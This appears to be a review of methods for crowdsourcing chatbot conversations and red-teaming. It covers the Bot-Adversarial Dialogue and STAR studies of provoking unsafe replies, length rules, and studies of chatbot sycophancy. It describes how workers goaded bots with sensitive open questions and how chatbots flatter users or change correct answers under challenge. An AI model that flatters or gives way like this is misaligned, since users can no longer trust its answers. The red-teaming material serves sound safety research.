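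Much of the other evidence comes from related work. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) measured the mental health of content moderators and suggests that red-teamers could face similar risks, but did not test red-teamers. In *Organization Matters* (2025), red-teamers consistently said that their institutions failed to acknowledge the psychological toll. One compared the work to taking part in psychological experiments for an hour or two. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) looks for remedies in other professions, including acting. The parallel seems apt, since a red-teamer may have to voice hateful views they don't hold.

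*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) lists ways to protect red-teamers, such as content warnings, breaks and letting them opt out or choose topics they can tolerate. These measures may also affect the data. A warning can change who accepts the job, and if workers choose their own topics, the most upsetting ones may receive the fewest attacks. The protections seem to justify these effects, but a requester who uses them should not take a lack of harmful replies on a topic as a sign that the model handles it well.

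Crowdworkers may need these protections more than most. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) notes that research on supporting people who work with harmful content has focused on full-time moderators with more formal contracts. According to *Locating Risk* (2025), automating routine labelling leaves people with more of the complex and sensitive tasks.

When AI models carry out the attacks, people still have to read disturbing material, because someone has to check the results. Feffer and colleagues used AI for both the attacks and the judging, but they had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the output themselves.

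## Does advice on strategy change how workers converse?

Workers told to attack a chatbot have a goal but must choose their own method. When researchers at Facebook gave crowdworkers this task in 2020, many of the workers began by swearing at the bot. The researchers rewrote the instructions to recommend a subtler approach, then estimated how the change affected what both the workers and the bot said. Other requesters have given workers advice for friendlier tasks, such as booking a clinic appointment or recommending a film, often because they feared the conversations would all be alike.

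### The Bot-Adversarial Dialogue task

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* describes a task called Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, in which workers had to chat naturally with a bot while trying to goad it into an unsafe reply. Each conversation lasted 14 turns, and the worker went first. After every reply, the worker estimated what share of the population would consider it unsafe, choosing from nearly 0%, under 10%, under 50%, and half or more. The researchers used ten bots, most of them versions of BlenderBot, and collected 5,784 conversations containing 78,874 messages.

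The conversations were meant mainly for training safety classifiers. Existing classifiers already caught obvious profanity, so workers who relied on it added little useful training data. The new instructions suggested that workers ask open questions about sensitive topics instead.

Two exchanges in the paper show how such questions can work. One worker asked, "Do you have a least favorite country?", and BlenderBot replied that it lived in the US and hated it there. Another asked whether the bot would kill someone if nobody could see, and the chatbot DialoGPT answered, "Of course I would." Neither question contains a word that would be on a list of obscenities.

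Many workers were still offensive. In 42% of the conversations, the worker wrote at least three messages that raters judged unsafe, a label that also covered inappropriate questions. The worker wrote no unsafe messages in only 16% of conversations.

### Fewer offensive messages from workers

The researchers estimated the effect of the new instructions with logistic regression, which relates the odds of an outcome to several factors at once. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If *p* is the probability that a message is unsafe, the model is:

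ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = base + the effects of the factors

The model's factors were the bot, the version of the instructions, the message's position in the conversation, the number of HITs the worker had accepted so far, and the number they completed in total. The researchers fitted the model to three outcomes.

| Factor | Unsafe bot reply, judged by later raters | Unsafe bot reply, judged by the worker in the chat | Unsafe message from the worker |
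|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −3.06 | −2.04 | −0.37 |
| New instructions | +0.19 | +0.70 | −0.36 |
| *Odds ratio for new instructions* | *1.21* | *2.01* | *0.70* |
| Each position later in the conversation | +0.14 | +0.14 | +0.11 |
| Each HIT accepted so far | +0.04 | +0.03 | +0.08 |
| Each HIT eventually completed | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.01 (not significant) |

Raising *e* to the power of the coefficient gives the odds ratio, the number by which a factor multiplies the odds. For workers' own messages, the coefficient for the new instructions is −0.36, which gives an odds ratio of *e*^−0.36, or about 0.70, so the odds of an unsafe message fell by about 30%.

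With the base term, this can be converted into probabilities. Under the old instructions, the odds that a worker's message was unsafe were *e*^−0.37, or 0.691, which is a probability of 0.691 / 1.691, or about 41%. Under the new ones, the total is −0.37 − 0.36 = −0.73, so the odds are 0.482 and the probability is 0.482 / 1.482, or about 33%. In this example, the new instructions prevent about eight unsafe messages for every hundred the workers send.

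The effect on the bots was smaller, at least according to the later raters. By the same calculation, the probability of an unsafe reply rises from 4.5% to 5.4%. These figures apply when all the other factors are at zero, roughly the start of a worker's first conversation with the baseline bot. At the tenth message, the same effect would raise the probability from 16.0% to 18.7%. The odds ratio is still 1.21, but the gap in percentage points is wider because unsafe replies are more common by then.

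The effect of +0.19 is only slightly larger than the effect of moving one message further into the conversation. Its p-value was below 0.05 but not below 0.001, so the true odds ratio could be barely above 1. Messages by the same worker also tend to resemble each other, and the paper does not mention adjusting for this. Without an adjustment, the results would look more certain than they are. The evidence is stronger for the drop in workers' own unsafe messages, which had a p-value below 0.001.

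It is surprising that the bots became less safe, because they replied offensively to about a third of offensive messages but only 12.9% of safe ones. If workers had just become more polite, there should have been fewer unsafe replies. Some of their new messages must have provoked the bots more often than the average safe message did, and open questions on sensitive topics are the most likely candidate. But the researchers did not count open questions, so there is clearer evidence that workers followed the advice to avoid offensive language than that they followed the advice on what to do instead.

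### Why did workers see a bigger effect than raters?

The new instructions doubled the odds of an unsafe reply according to the workers in the chat, but raised them by about a fifth according to people who read the conversations later. In *Bot-Adversarial Dialogue for Safe Conversational Agents*, a later version of the study, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2021) explain that the two groups defined "unsafe" differently.

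A reply counted as unsafe if the worker in the chat gave any answer other than "nearly 0%", so even one that might bother only one person in twenty was unsafe. The later raters instead looked for hate speech, personal attacks, profanity or other offensive content, and counted a message as safe if they found none.

Under these definitions, the worker could easily rate BlenderBot's remark about hating the US "under 10%", which makes it unsafe, while a rater sees nothing to label. Open questions on sensitive subjects probably produce more of these borderline replies than swearing does. The new instructions could therefore have affected the workers' count more than the raters', even if everyone labelled carefully.

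The instructions may also have changed how workers labelled. A worker who has just read that sensitive topics can lead to unsafe replies may be quicker to see a problem in a clumsy answer about religion. Workers were also judging their own success, since their job was to provoke unsafe replies. The raters had no such stake, so 1.21 is probably the better measure of how much the replies changed.

But it may be slightly too low. The raters often disagreed, and their agreement score was 0.53, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If their mistakes were random, the two versions of the instructions would look more alike than they were. Xu and colleagues also think workers in a chat are usually more engaged than people who only read it. In the final dataset, they therefore counted a reply as unsafe if the worker thought at least half the population would object, even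 if every rater disagreed.

### Practice, persistence and timing

The researchers do not report assigning the two versions at random, so the regression has to separate the effect of the new wording from the effects of practice and self-selection.

Workers did seem to improve with practice. With each HIT a worker had already accepted, the odds that later raters would judge a bot reply unsafe rose by about 4%. Workers also succeeded more often as a conversation went on, which the researchers attribute to their finding that particular bot's weak points. The bots may have contributed too, since they often copied what people wrote and could draw on offensive remarks from earlier in the conversation.

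To separate the effect of practice from self-selection, the researchers looked only at each worker's first HIT, before anyone had practiced. Workers who later repeated the task were already better at provoking unsafe replies than those who did it only once. Each additional HIT a worker eventually completed was associated with roughly 10% higher odds of provoking an unsafe reply on the first. The researchers considered this self-selection helpful because letting people repeat the task yields more conversations from those who are good at it.

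The new instructions also had an effect in this group, with an odds ratio of about 1.35. Practice cannot explain this effect, so it is useful evidence that the change in instructions mattered. But people who first took the job after the change may still have differed from those who came earlier. Xu and colleagues warn against using the collection data to compare bots because workers' skill and experience varied over time, and the same warning applies to comparing instructions.

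The regression also adjusts for the bot, and the bots differed widely in how often they were offensive. During collection, 9.9% of replies from BlenderBot with one of the safety classifiers were offensive, compared with 29.4% from BlenderBot without one and 89.5% from a bot set to be hostile. The adjustment is reliable only if the same bots appeared under both sets of instructions.

Experience seems to have made workers' own messages less safe, which worked against the advice. Each HIT already accepted raised the odds that a worker's message was unsafe by about 8%, so four or five would cancel out the effect of the new instructions. Workers may have learned that offending the bot was an effective way to provoke it. The model uses the same rate of increase for both versions of the instructions, so it can't show whether the odds rose as quickly for workers who read the new advice as for everyone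 else.

### Giving different workers different instructions

The new instructions gave everyone the same advice, which might replace one common strategy with another. A collection full of subtle questions could leave out the crude attacks that a bot will also face. When testing their bots, Xu and colleagues noticed that a bot that repeats what people write might cope well with subtle questions but would swear whenever someone swore at it. They therefore added a second test with 180 examples from a collection of toxic Wikipedia comments. They did not measure whether the conversations became more or less varied under the new instructions.

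A requester can also vary the instructions. In *Designing Instructions in Crowdsourcing for Collecting Diverse Task-Oriented Dialogue Data*, Hentona, Tomomatsu and colleagues (2023) generated different instructions for each person playing the receptionist or the patient in conversations about booking a clinic appointment. Real receptionists ask questions, explain things, suggest other times and sometimes negotiate a compromise, but crowdworkers who all receive the same instructions may just ask for a time and accept the first one offered.

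In an invented example, one worker's instructions are to play a patient who finishes work at six and wants to see a particular doctor. The other's are to play a receptionist whose schedule shows only morning appointments for that doctor. The two have something to negotiate, although neither has read any advice about negotiating. If the next patient is free all day but unsure which department to visit, the conversation will need more explanation and less bargaining.

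Hentona and colleagues collected about 100 conversations this way. They varied the instructions throughout, so we can't tell how much more monotonous the conversations would have been with a single version. Still, giving people different problems seems very likely to produce different conversations.

### Coaching workers one message at a time

Joko, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Doing Personal LAPS*, had a language model advise workers throughout the conversation. They wanted conversations in which an assistant learns about someone's tastes and recommends recipes or films. One worker wrote both sides, playing the assistant and also answering as themselves. The method worked as follows:

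1. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from OpenAI, chose the assistant's next step, such as asking about preferences or making a recommendation.
2. It used the conversation so far, and any preferences saved from earlier sessions, to write very short guidance on how to reply.
3. The worker wrote the assistant's message in their own words, then replied as the user.
4. After the session, GPT-4 listed the preferences the worker had mentioned. The worker checked the list, and the software saved it for the next session.

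This produced 1,406 conversations. The researchers had first tried giving workers complete replies to reword, some of them written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The resulting conversations were much alike, and workers often accepted a model's reply unchanged if it was grammatical. Short guidance avoids this because it gives workers no finished sentence to accept. The researchers describe these trials only briefly and give no scores, so the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

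The researchers did measure how varied the final conversations were. One measure, Dist-2, divides the number of different two-word sequences in a text by the total number of two-word sequences. "I like soup and I like rice" has six such sequences, but "I like" appears twice, so its score is 5/6, or 0.83. Longer texts repeat more word sequences, so the researchers compared samples of about 7,000 words.

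Having a person write the messages made the wording more varied than having GPT-4 play both roles with the same guidance. The recipe conversations scored 0.650 with a person and 0.597 with GPT-4 alone, and the film conversations scored 0.666 and 0.559.

The comparison with uncoached workers shows no sign that coaching added much variety. *Taskmaster-1* includes conversations in which one worker wrote both sides without guidance from a model. These scored 0.644, and they were slightly more varied than the coached ones on another measure, which checks how much messages overlap with one another. The datasets cover different tasks, so small differences mean little. Coaching seems to have helped workers with a harder task while keeping about as much variety as they would have produced anyway. *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (Joko, 2026) likewise describes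 the method as preserving the diversity of human-written conversations.

Both measures also capture only wording. Every coached conversation was supposed to follow the same stages, from greeting to questions, recommendation and goodbye. In the first session, the assistant also had to ask about essential preferences before optional ones. Two conversations could therefore share hardly any phrases and still follow the same plan. A shared plan may be fine for training a recommendation system, but a requester who wants to learn how people naturally ask about each other's tastes would mostly be studying the model's plan.

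### Assigning targets to red-teamers

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, gave red-teamers much more specific assignments. They argue that people with open-ended instructions tend to choose familiar or easy attacks, so many of them find the same faults and miss others. To avoid this, their software generated instructions with random combinations of up to five elements:

- a safety rule to make the model break
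- a low, medium or high level of adversariality
- a use to imitate, such as searching for information or entertainment
- a topic, which the red-teamer could choose but had to settle on before starting
- a demographic group to target, if the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes

In January 2024, 225 people used these instructions in 8,360 conversations with an unnamed company's model. The researchers compared a sample with two earlier collections: Anthropic's red-team attacks and conversations from a red-teaming event at the hacker conference DEF CON. They used software to sort these conversations, and a set of real conversations that users had flagged, into 20 themes. The table gives each collection's three most common themes, with shares calculated from the researchers' counts.

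| Collection | Most common themes | Combined share |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | Gender and race bias, especially about women (25%); racism (16%); medical topics (14%) | 56% |
| Anthropic | Help with malicious acts (21%); creative writing and sexual content (16%); crime (15%) | 52% |
| DEF CON | Refusals and AI training (18%); personal and financial data (13%); passwords and account security (12%) | 43% |

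By this measure, STAR's conversations were slightly more concentrated than the others, but their most common themes were the ones the instructions had assigned. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that structured instructions give a requester more control over what people attack without making the attacks cluster more. The counts mostly support this, though they also show that detailed instructions don't necessarily widen the range of subjects.

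The researchers acknowledge that the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions, because they took the other collections from earlier projects. The three groups attacked different models, and someone at a hacker conference may be more interested in passwords than the average recruit.

The benefit of structure is clearer within the area the researchers wanted to test. Attacks were spread fairly evenly across most combinations of race and gender. This let the researchers see that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes and hate about some groups of non-white women, even though comparing races or genders separately showed no significant difference. With open-ended instructions, they might not have had enough conversations about each group to notice this pattern.

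STAR's software chose the elements at random, so the study includes a randomized experiment, which the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue study lacked. Weidinger and colleagues used the random assignment to study how the model treated different groups. Researchers could use the same data to study how red-teamers changed their language when told to be more or less adversarial, without comparing people who took the job at different times.

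### How much guidance is useful?

Instructions for red-teamers now often include a lot of guidance. In a 2026 review, Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for people tended to be long and focused on a particular domain, while those for AI attackers varied more in length and usually targeted harm in general. Many of the exercises with human red-teamers also specified the expertise required, in some cases a highly specialised degree.

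Detailed instructions can make conversations alike if every worker receives the same ones. STAR and the clinic study avoid this by varying the task. This seems a better way to get variety than asking each worker to be original, because the requester can know which approaches have already been used, while a worker sees only a few conversations.

People can keep only so much in mind while chatting, so Weidinger and colleagues used no more than five elements and never combined more than two demographic traits. Some raters still disagreed about what the rules meant, for instance whether a story containing a harmful stereotype broke one. Detailed assignments may also hinder specialists, who might know a better line of attack than the one the software picked. The researchers suggest letting specialists treat the assignment as a starting point they can depart from.

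## How do rules on length change the conversation?

Requesters usually set a minimum length for a conversation, a maximum, or both. Workers may therefore have to keep going after they have run out of things to say, or stop when they have just reached an interesting subject. None of the requesters discussed here randomly assigned people to different length rules, so most of the evidence comes from comparing what people did with what the rules required.

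### Four kinds of limit

- *A minimum number of turns* keeps people talking after they would otherwise have stopped. They may find a new subject, or they may pad. Lee, Hartmann and colleagues (2023), in *Prompted LLMs as Chatbot Modules for Long Open-domain Conversation*, required 20 turns with a chatbot and seem to have expected padding. They told workers to average more than three words per message and not to repeat generic ones.
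- *A maximum number of turns* can end a conversation before it gets past the basics. Someone who knows that only two messages remain may also avoid a subject that takes some explaining.
- *A time limit* gives fast typists more turns than slow ones, and a slow chatbot uses up the person's time. The average wait for a reply in the tests by Lee and colleagues ranged from 0.8 to 16.3 seconds, depending on the chatbot. In four minutes, the slowest could reply 14 times at most, even if the person typed instantly.
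- *A limit on words per message* changes how much people can say at once. Persona-Chat's cap of 15 words left room for little more than one fact. By contrast, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026), in *Talk2AI*, required at least 50 words in a person's first message, which rules out opening with "Hi!"

Requesters can limit the model's messages too. Kirk and colleagues told the models in PRISM to keep replies to about 50 words, so that participants would not be swayed by length in their ratings or get tired from reading. This probably also affected what participants wrote, since a 50-word answer about a topic like abortion leaves out a lot that they could ask about.

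### Does a minimum become a target?

Researchers count turns differently, so their rules on length can look more alike than they are. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022), a study of four chatbots, counts each message as a turn. In PRISM, a turn is a person's message together with the model's reply. A ten-message conversation would have ten turns in the first study and five in the second.

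| Study | Rule | What counts as a turn | Average length in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finch and colleagues | At least 30 turns | One message | 30.3 |
| Kirk and colleagues | At least 2 turns, varying between 2 and 10 | A message and the reply | About 7 |
| Lee and colleagues | 20 turns | A message and the reply | About 40 |
| Carrillo and colleagues | Exactly 10 turns | A message and the reply | 20 |

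The 46 undergraduates who chatted for Finch and colleagues received a $5 gift card for every six conversations and nothing extra for longer ones. Their 400 conversations averaged 30.3 messages, only 0.3 more than the minimum of 30. If every conversation met the minimum, roughly two-thirds or more must have stopped at exactly 30 messages, because each one that continued added at least one message to the total.

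Kirk and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking people to vary the length of their conversations. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns, but two turns was the most common length, and the number of conversations dropped sharply after that. People did vary the length somewhat, since only 74 participants stopped at two turns every time. But each extra turn meant rating two more replies, which were often similar because they came from the same model. Some questions also need only one answer, so even a two-turn minimum made those conversations longer than they would have been.

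The four-week ChatGPT trial required participants to talk for at least five minutes a day. The two groups given daily prompts averaged close to five minutes, while the group that could choose any topic averaged about a minute more. Because participants were randomly assigned to groups, this is some evidence that people are more likely to treat a minimum as a target when someone else picks the subject.

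### What can a short conversation not test?

Some chatbots can write a decent reply but can't keep a conversation going. Before their main study, Finch and colleagues had ten students try six chatbots in 30-message conversations. They dropped two, DukeNet and CEM, which averaged 1.9 and 1.1 out of 5 for quality even though they could write reasonable single replies. The other four averaged between 3.3 and 4.1. There were only about ten conversations per chatbot, but the gap is wide. All six might have passed a test of single replies.

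Longer conversations also give bots more chances to repeat themselves. In tests by Lee and colleagues, one version of BlenderBot 3 repeated itself in 11 of 27 conversations. Leaving those conversations out raised its average rating from 2.9 to 3.5 out of 5. Bots can also look safer in a short test, since they became more likely to give unsafe replies as the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations went on.

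Memory is the most obvious ability that short chats leave untested. *LONGMEMEVAL* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests five abilities: extracting information from earlier chats, combining information from several of them, reasoning about time, keeping up with changes, and declining to answer when the information isn't there. Suppose someone tells an assistant in March that they are vegetarian and in May that they have started eating fish. A single five-message chat can't test whether the assistant will take this change into account when it suggests meals in June.

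A requester can test memory more cheaply by supplying the earlier conversation, so workers don't have to write it. Lee and colleagues showed workers a dialogue of ten turns and had them ask a chatbot about it for six more. They limited how much text the model could read at once, so the old dialogue did not fit. Workers preferred the replies of a version with a separate memory 67.2% of the time and those of the same model without one 22.2% of the time. But workers told to ask about an earlier conversation will test a chatbot's memory harder than most users would.

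### Catching up after an imagined gap

Xu, Szlam and Weston (2021), in *Beyond Goldfish Memory*, wanted conversations that resumed over days or weeks. Crowdworkers' jobs typically last a few minutes, and bringing the same two people back together would have been impractical, so the researchers asked workers to pretend they were resuming an earlier conversation. The resulting dataset, Multi-Session Chat, starts with conversations from Persona-Chat and continues some of them for up to four more sessions.

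For each new session, the researchers randomly chose a gap of one to seven hours or one to seven days. They told workers to chat for six turns "as if you were catching up since last time you two spoke", and to keep anything they added consistent with the personal details already mentioned. The later sessions averaged just under 12 messages, so "six turns" evidently meant six messages each. The workers had not necessarily played the characters before, and they relied mainly on a summary of the earlier sessions written by other workers.

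A worker who has just been given a list of facts about a partner and told to catch up will probably mention one of those facts straight away. The researchers' measurements suggest that workers drew on the earlier conversation most in their opening messages. They used perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the real next message a higher probability. Giving a model the earlier conversation lowered perplexity only from 9.46 to 9.18 across the second session, but from 9.96 to 7.55 for the opening message alone.

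The length of the imagined gap seems to have mattered much less. Removing the information about how much time had passed barely changed the perplexity, even for opening messages. Perhaps workers wrote much the same things whether they imagined a gap of three hours or five days, although a model from that period could also have missed subtle differences.

The dataset did reveal a serious weakness in the chatbots of 2021. BlenderBot could read only the last 128 tokens, which are words or parts of words, while a five-session conversation averaged 1,614. Xu and colleagues had workers talk to different models as if starting a fifth session, with 15 messages in each conversation. BlenderBot referred to the other person's topics in 14.5% of its replies, compared with 33.8% for a model that stored summaries. BlenderBot's average rating was 3.14 out of 5, and the other model's was 3.65. The 128-token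 limit is now outdated, but the method still works, because having workers imagine earlier sessions lets a short conversation test memory.

Training on short conversations also made a model worse at predicting later sessions. A model trained only on first sessions had a perplexity of 11.4 on second sessions, compared with 9.21 for a model also trained on second sessions. Adding a fourth session to the training data made almost no difference.

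Researchers still use the dataset, and *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations* (2026) describes it as mimicking how people build relationships over time. The characters' relationships continue from session to session, but the workers playing them may never have met before.

### Longer conversations collected since 2025

Some recent datasets collect conversations that run over days. The ten participants in *REALTALK* each had two partners and had to send at least 50 messages a day. The guidelines asked for friendly conversation with small talk, personal stories and references to time such as "last friday". Each pair wrote between 691 and 861 words a day on average. If both people met the quota, their messages averaged seven to nine words. People often send short messages on a phone anyway, but a quota counted in messages gives them another reason to split one thought across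 several messages.

The participants in these conversations gradually became more intimate over multiple sessions, a change that a single session cannot show. Conversations simulated by language models, by contrast, often started out intimate. Language models from early 2025 also had trouble answering questions about what the participants had said.

Carrillo and colleagues had people talk to the same AI model about the same topic, such as climate change, once a week for four weeks. Each conversation had to last ten turns, which is a lot for one topic, so the interface showed cards suggesting that people ask for details, give counterarguments or question the AI's certainty. These cards probably made the conversations more argumentative. The researchers also secretly instructed the model never to let the user change the subject. The length rule also affected who ended up in the data, because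 the researchers discarded unfinished sessions and kept only people who had completed all four. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 770 remained, and they may have been unusually willing to argue with an AI.

*RealCompanion* (2026) comes from everyday use of an AI companion app. Ten people and their companions exchanged 27,218 messages over 430 active days, or about 63 a day, including long stretches in which nobody asked for anything. These conversations are closer to ordinary chat than paid sessions are, but the app also prolongs contact by rewarding daily use with a streak and by having the companion send the first message, which it did on 217 of the 430 days.

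### Length rules in two studies of sycophancy

Short conversations are still common in research on how chatbots affect people. Two 2026 studies of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users, limit the conversations in different ways.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policy topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of a chatbot. The instructions asked for at least four exchanges, each consisting of a message and a reply, and suggested ending after about six or seven. But a fault in the interface let some people stop early, and the average was 3.41 exchanges, with a maximum of seven. If every discussion had at least one exchange, at least about a fifth must have had fewer than four. The written instruction was evidently not enough to make everyone reach the minimum when the interface didn't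 enforce it.

To prevent padding, the researchers also had a language model check each message and reject those that seemed intended only to raise the turn count, along with bare replies such as "I agree". People therefore had to give reasons or ask questions where they might just have said "ok" in an ordinary chat. Naveed and Fain do not compare conversations with and without this check.

The number of exchanges, used as a measure of engagement, did not differ significantly across the four versions, with averages from 3.28 to 3.57. But people told they should stop after six or seven exchanges have little room to show that they are enjoying themselves by continuing. In a separate task, people revised an email with the chatbot's help. They had to give at least two rounds of feedback, and they averaged 3.06 exchanges. Having a draft to improve may have given them a better reason to continue.

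Participants rated the chatbot version instructed to put accuracy first as less respectful than the other three, but these ratings are close to first impressions because they followed only three or four exchanges. Over a month, people might get used to blunt replies or grow tired of flattery, and the researchers recommend longer studies. Short conversations can still reveal some kinds of sycophancy. When the researchers had a simulated user repeatedly challenge the chatbot's answers, the chatbot usually first changed its answer in the early turns, if it changed it at all.

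*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) limited time instead of turns. Its 1,510 participants made decisions such as how much money to give a stranger, and discussed some of them with a chatbot first. Each chat had to last between 2.5 and 4 minutes. The researchers promised to pay an extra $0.25 to the half of participants whose conversations they judged most "engaged and on-topic".

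The average chat lasted three minutes and contained about nine messages. Because 87% of chats ended before the four-minute limit, the researchers conclude that most people had as much time as they wanted. The maximum does seem to have been long enough for most people, but the average chat was only half a minute longer than the minimum, so many people may have left as soon as they could. Participants wrote about 80 words per chat. The interface supplied an opening message that they could edit or send unchanged, and the one for giving money to a stranger was 38 words long. If the total includes these openings, people may have written only about half of the words.

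The main finding was that talking to the chatbot led people who had been leaning in opposite directions to make more similar decisions. The size of this effect was not correlated with how long people chatted. But the rules let chat lengths differ by only 90 seconds, and people chose when to stop within that range, so we can't infer much from this result about the effect of a half-hour conversation.

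The bonus could have mattered more than the time limit, since few people outside a study are paid to stay on topic. Participants may have asked more questions, or considered the chatbot's arguments more carefully, than they would have at home. Conlon and Schwardmann offered the bonus to everyone, so there is no group without it for comparison.

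## How does wording affect whether workers understand the task?

Naveed and Fain asked people for at least four exchanges with a chatbot, but some stopped sooner. Someone who stopped after two may have counted each message as an exchange. Others may not have read the instruction, or may have understood it but wanted to finish early. The transcripts would look the same in all three cases, but clearer wording would mainly help the people who miscounted.

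Researchers have mostly studied the clarity of instructions in tasks with right answers, such as labelling images or searching the web. Their experiments suggest that even conscientious workers make mistakes when the wording is ambiguous, and do better once the requester resolves the ambiguity. None of the experiments described here measured a conversation, so applying their results to chat requires some inference.

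### Telling the three failures apart

When workers misread instructions, several of them often make the same mistake. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) explains that a majority vote can correct occasional random errors but may amplify errors that workers share. The paper also distinguishes difficult cases, which an expert could settle, from ambiguous ones, which would puzzle even an expert because the instructions don't cover them. Even a seemingly simple question like "Is there a dog in this image?" is ambiguous when the image shows a wolf or a toy dog.

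A mistake that many workers make in their conversations only hints that they misread the instructions. If many stop after two exchanges, for example, they may have misread the rule in the same way, or the interface may not let them leave sooner. Asking workers what they think the rule is tells researchers more. *Sprout* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2018) uses gated instructions, which require workers to complete a short tutorial and then pass a set of test questions before they can start. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) took four test questions from interview quotes that people had already labelled with very high agreement. This was sensible, because a worker who gets an ambiguous quote "wrong" may still have understood the instructions.

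Requesters use attention checks to find out whether workers are reading. A typical check is a line in the middle of a text that tells them to choose a particular answer. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) reports a failure rate of 22.34% in a simple task about a hypothetical product, even though the researchers had recruited workers with strong records. An earlier study it cites found that only 2.6% of workers with high approval ratings failed a check, so the rate evidently depends a lot on the sample and the check. Such checks test attention rather than understanding, as Bragg and colleagues point out, so a worker can pass one and still misread a word like "exchange".

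Workers who take shortcuts usually know the rule. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023) surveyed Mechanical Turk workers about tasks with a minimum response time, and 41.5% said they used the extra time to work on other things. These workers understood and obeyed the rule, but didn't give the task the extra thought that the rule was meant to encourage. Most workers may not cut corners this way, however. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) found that satisficing, or doing the least a requester will accept, affected only a small portion of long-term workers.

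| What went wrong | Evidence that would point to it | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The worker misread the rule | Passes an attention check but explains the rule incorrectly, often in the same way as others | Clearer wording |
| The worker did not read it | Fails an attention check and can't say what the rule was | Shorter instructions, or a test before starting |
| The worker chose the quicker course | Explains the rule correctly but doesn't follow it, or follows it only on paper | Different pay, or software that enforces the rule |

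Asking workers about the rule can change their behavior, since a worker who expects a test will probably read more carefully. A requester could ask a random half of the workers before the chat and the other half afterwards to see whether the question affects what they do.

### The audit behind the claim about comprehension

Smith and colleagues claim that wording affects understanding, citing an audit of Mechanical Turk by Huynh and colleagues. Jessica Huynh registered as a new worker and looked at the available language and speech tasks at noon every day from August 25 to 31, 2021. She found 102 different tasks (HITs) and could view 56 of them.

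Fifteen of the 56, or 27%, had faulty instructions:

- Twelve were incomplete, with definitions or examples for only some of the categories that workers had to use.
- Two were unrelated to the work. They made sense when read but did not help with the task itself.
- One was vague enough to allow several interpretations.

None was completely unclear. Another common problem was technical faults, such as pages that would not load, which affected 14 HITs.

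The audit is good evidence that new workers often encountered poor instructions that week. But Huynh and colleagues did not vary any wording or measure how well workers understood it, so the audit can't show that wording affects comprehension. It also missed 46 HITs that a new worker could not open, whose instructions may have been better or worse.

Its relevance to conversations is also limited. The most common fault was a missing definition or example for a category, which matters a great deal when workers sort sentences into categories. Instructions for a chat rarely include a list of categories, and their problems are more likely to come from words such as "natural" or "engaging".

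### Do workers find instructions clear?

Most workers say a task is clear when researchers show it to them and ask. In *Confusing the Crowd*, Wu and Quinn (2017) had 167 workers rate screenshots of 135 HITs, each from a different requester. The average score for vocabulary, logical order and how well the instructions specified the data was 4.10 out of 5. In *Clarity is a Worthwhile Quality*, Gadiraju, Yang and Bozzon (2017) collected five clarity ratings for each of 7,100 Mechanical Turk tasks from 2013 and 2014, and the average was 3.77 out of 5.

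Workers are more critical when they look back on their own experience. Gadiraju and colleagues also surveyed 100 workers on another platform, CrowdFlower. About half said up to 30% of the tasks they had worked on were unclear, 37% said between 31% and 60% were, and 14% said more than 60% were. They complained of vague or inconsistent instructions, too many words, difficult English and a lack of examples.

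Wu and Quinn offer several explanations for the high ratings. People who see only a screenshot may miss problems that would become obvious once they started work. Confusing tasks may also be especially memorable, or requesters who wrote poor instructions may have given up on the platform after getting poor results.

Workers' ratings of an instruction's clarity can be a poor measure of their understanding, because they may not notice that the instruction is ambiguous. *TaskLint* (Manam, Thomas and Quinn, 2022) gives the example "Find the latitude and longitude of Washington," which is easy to read but could refer to the city or the state. Someone who thinks only of the city would probably rate the instruction as perfectly clear.

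Gadiraju and colleagues divide clarity into goal clarity (how clear the desired outcome is) and role clarity (how clear the steps are). Workers said both mattered to their judgement of a task, with the goal mattering slightly more. Conversation instructions can easily be clear about the steps but not the goal. "Send at least eight messages of no more than 15 words" is precise, but a worker still doesn't know what kind of conversation the requester wants.

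### Testing the usual advice

Wu and Quinn also tested common advice for writing instructions. They wrote a control version of a task that broke seven guidelines, and seven other versions that each followed one of them. The guidelines included using bullet points, giving examples, naming the tools needed and explaining why work might be rejected. Workers had to find information in a picture and enter it in a specified format, which included shortening a web address. A total of 120 workers took part, 15 for each version.

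No version was significantly more accurate than the control. Naming the tools raised accuracy by 30 percentage points, but a difference had to exceed 32 points to count as significant. Each version had so few people that the experiment could have missed effects that would matter to a requester, so this result is weak evidence that the advice doesn't work. The versions also didn't differ significantly in how long workers took or how much they enjoyed the task.

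Workers whose instructions named the tools to use were significantly more accurate than those whose instructions followed the guideline on explaining rejections or the one on keeping questions independent. Workers given examples were also significantly more accurate than those whose instructions kept questions independent. Many workers had failed to shorten the web address, and naming the tools and giving examples both helped with this step. The guidelines seem to have helped when they addressed a mistake workers were making, which is a good reason to look for mistakes before rewriting instructions.

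### What happens when someone resolves the ambiguity?

*WingIt* (Manam and Quinn, 2018) provides the clearest evidence that ambiguity can mislead people who are trying to get a task right. Manam and Quinn planted 65 ambiguities in 34 web-search tasks. One task asked for the release date of "the Harry Potter movie" without saying which film. They randomly assigned 304 workers to five conditions. One group just did the tasks. Workers in the other groups could either ask a question or edit the instructions, and had to guess what the requester meant, earning a bonus of $0.10 for a correct guess and $0.05 for a wrong one.

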